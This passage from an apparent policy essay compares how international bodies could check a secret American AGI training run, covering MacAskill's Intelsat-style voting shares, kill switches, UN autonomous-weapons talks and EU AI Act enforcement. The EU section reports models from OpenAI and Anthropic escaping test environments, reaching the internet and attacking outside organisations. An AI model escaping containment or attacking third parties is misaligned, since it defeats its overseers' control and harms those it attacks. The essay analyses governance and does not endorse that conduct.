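If companies bought all the available shares, the United States would have two-thirds of the votes by itself. The only remaining check would be the rule that six founders must agree to a major decision, which lets any four founders block it. But the draft treaty text in MacAskill's appendix omits that rule, possibly by mistake, and requires only two-thirds of the votes. Under that version, the United States could change the treaty or release a model without any ally's agreement.

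The United States can block an inspection, a halt or a penalty against the American developer in every version. The appendix lists enforcement as a major decision, which needs two-thirds of the votes, and the last column shows that the other members never hold even half. The United States could therefore block an inspection even if it were classed as an ordinary decision.

A British developer would be more exposed. The United States would need the support of five of the eight other founders and, if countries had bought all the shares for sale, 14.7 percentage points from other voters. Those eight founders together hold only 15 points, so the seven besides Britain probably could not supply all 14.7, but a few votes from other members would make up the difference. A Chinese developer would be even more exposed. MacAskill wants China to join, but not as a founder, so China would have only the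 votes it bought and its portion of the 10%.

Recusing the United States would remove its veto. If countries had bought all the shares for sale, 48 points would remain, and a two-thirds majority would require 32. The other founders and the countries that had bought shares would together have 38, enough to act. However, recusal would also increase every other member's share of the vote. If China had bought 17 of the 23 points for sale, it would hold over a third of the remaining votes and could block any decision about an American company. The United States would be very unlikely to join on those terms.

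MacAskill chose 52% because the likely alternative is American control of AGI with no formal role for other countries. As further checks, his proposal would equip the project's data centres with kill switches that the leaders of all the founding members could use, and would place half of the computing power outside the United States. If technically possible, the founders would also hold separate parts of each encrypted model, so that nobody could use the model unless six of the nine agreed.

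If one leader can operate a kill switch alone, New Zealand could stop a run that all the other founders together could not vote to stop. However, the switches would be in the project's own data centres, so they would work against an American contractor that misused the project but not against a developer with a secret site elsewhere. Against such a developer, the allies would have to use their position in the chip industry. The Netherlands, for example, could stop supplying the machines that make advanced chips. MacAskill discusses such threats as a way to persuade the United States to join, and they might also serve as an unofficial penalty if it cheated.

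### What the original Intelsat allowed

MacAskill's model is Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964. Its members' votes depended on how much they used the system, which they first estimated from international telephone traffic. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), this gave the United States 60.1% of the votes at the start, and a limit on new members' votes ensured that the US share could never fall below 50.5%.

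The extra 12.5% that the United States needed for important decisions was nearly a third of the other members' votes. It would need almost exactly the same proportion under MacAskill's plan if countries bought all the shares. The reduction to 8.5% after 60 days applied only to some decisions, such as budgets, contracts and launches. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

The allies could therefore refuse to support an American plan, but they could not adopt one that the United States opposed. This American veto mattered less for satellites because Intelsat bought and operated equipment and did not have to judge whether an American company was endangering the other members. Its success with satellites is weak evidence that the same voting rules would suit a body that does have to make that judgment.

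The United States later gave up its majority, which may be the more useful precedent. The founders had called the 1964 arrangements temporary, and the permanent ones that took effect in 1973 limited the United States to 40% of the votes. A similar limit in an AI body would leave the other members with 60%. They could order an inspection by simple majority if nearly all of them agreed, but even together they would fall short of two-thirds.

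MacAskill's plan is also temporary. Members would negotiate a permanent agreement within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. In 1964 all the parties expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, which gave the allies a reason to wait. Forethought acknowledges that the American lead in AI might grow instead, and that the United States might then be less willing to give up influence. A country that already had AGI would also need its partners' money or chips much less.

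### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Before a body can apply a rule to a developer, its members have to agree on the rule. Agreeing by consensus can take a long time, and the clearest example for AI is the talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties.

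Governments have discussed these weapons there since 2014. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), a few military powers that are investing in them, especially India, Israel, Russia and the United States, repeatedly used the consensus rule to block negotiations on a binding treaty. The weapons' developers often sell to their own home governments.

The parties tried again at a conference in Geneva in November 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Brazil and six other countries proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules. Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, and the United States then suggested five years of talks on voluntary guidelines, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026). The delegates reached a compromise at 4:30 on Saturday morning, after the conference was due to end.

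The compromise gives government experts two years to draft an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. After that, the parties will need consensus again to adopt anything. The text uses a weaker word than "negotiate" because some delegations would not accept that term, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that arguments over procedure also kept the conference from reviewing how members were carrying out the existing convention.

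A vote would have gone very differently. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3 (Belarus, North Korea and Russia), with 15 abstentions. But that resolution only arranged a meeting, which is much easier to support than a ban. In October 2026, 163 states in one of the Assembly's committees backed a call to negotiate an instrument.

Before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) quoted a campaigner who accused some states of "weaponizing" consensus. The usual defence of consensus has some merit here, because a ban that Russia and the United States refused to join would not cover many of the most important weapons. But the two-year mandate does not commit those two states to anything. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement"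 and noted that a binding agreement was still possible.

Consensus can therefore protect the American developer at two stages. Its government can first spend years keeping a ban on the training run out of the treaty, and can then block an inspection once the treaty exists.

### Where the home state has no vote

The European Union can act against American developers without US consent because it is regulating its own market. Its AI Act applies to companies that offer models in the EU, wherever they are based. The European Commission enforces the rules for the most capable models, and no American official takes part in its decisions.

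The first serious test began in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. The European Commission asked both companies for information in October and received their latest replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). The Commission has confirmed only that it requested information and is studying the answers.

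For a breach, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's access to the EU market, as The Next Web reported in August. No international body described in earlier sections can fine a private AI company or bar it from 27 countries.

However, these powers are poorly suited to the secret training run. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover models still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official said the EU would not apply the rules during the test phase, but would apply them once a model escaped and affected the European market, as happened at Hugging Face. If the American developer keeps its model inside the data centre, the Commission may have no case until something goes wrong. KultureGeek points out that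 Article 55 of the Act also requires developers to assess and reduce risks that arise during development, so the companies and the Commission may end up in court over when the Act starts to apply.

Even with a strong case, the Commission could not stop the training, or send inspectors into a building in Texas without American consent. It could only make the finished model less profitable, and a developer that expected to build the world's most powerful AI might accept the loss of European customers. The threat of losing those customers works best on companies that already earn a lot in Europe and plan to stay.

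The United States also has influence without a vote. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings to increase the tension. Such pressure can work, as it did when American threats helped to postpone the shipping charge. But the Commission is harder to divide than a meeting of more than a hundred governments, many of them small and dependent on American trade.

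The United States has no vote in the EU, and American developers there face a regulator created by the governments of their European competitors. But they can challenge fines in the EU's courts, which gives them more protection than most international councils offer.

### Results for the American developer

The table assumes the United States opposes every step. "Chip-based rules" means the version in which every approving state must sign each update and a chip keeps running as long as any one of them licenses it.

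| Arrangement | Can it inspect the secret site? | Can it stop the run? | Can it penalise the United States? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | No, the United States can veto the inspection | No, the United States can veto a pause | Not by a vote, but China may act alone |
| Chip-based rules | The proposal has no voting rule for this | Yes if existing rules forbid the run and the chips obey them, otherwise no | Not by switching off its chips, unless it agrees |
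| Intelsat for AGI | No, the others hold at most 48% of the votes | No, except with kill switches in the project's own data centres | No, the others hold at most 48% of the votes |
| Autonomous weapons convention | No, it has no rule on such runs | No | No |
| EU AI Act | No, but it can demand information from the company | No, but it can restrict sales of the model in the EU | No, but it can fine the company |
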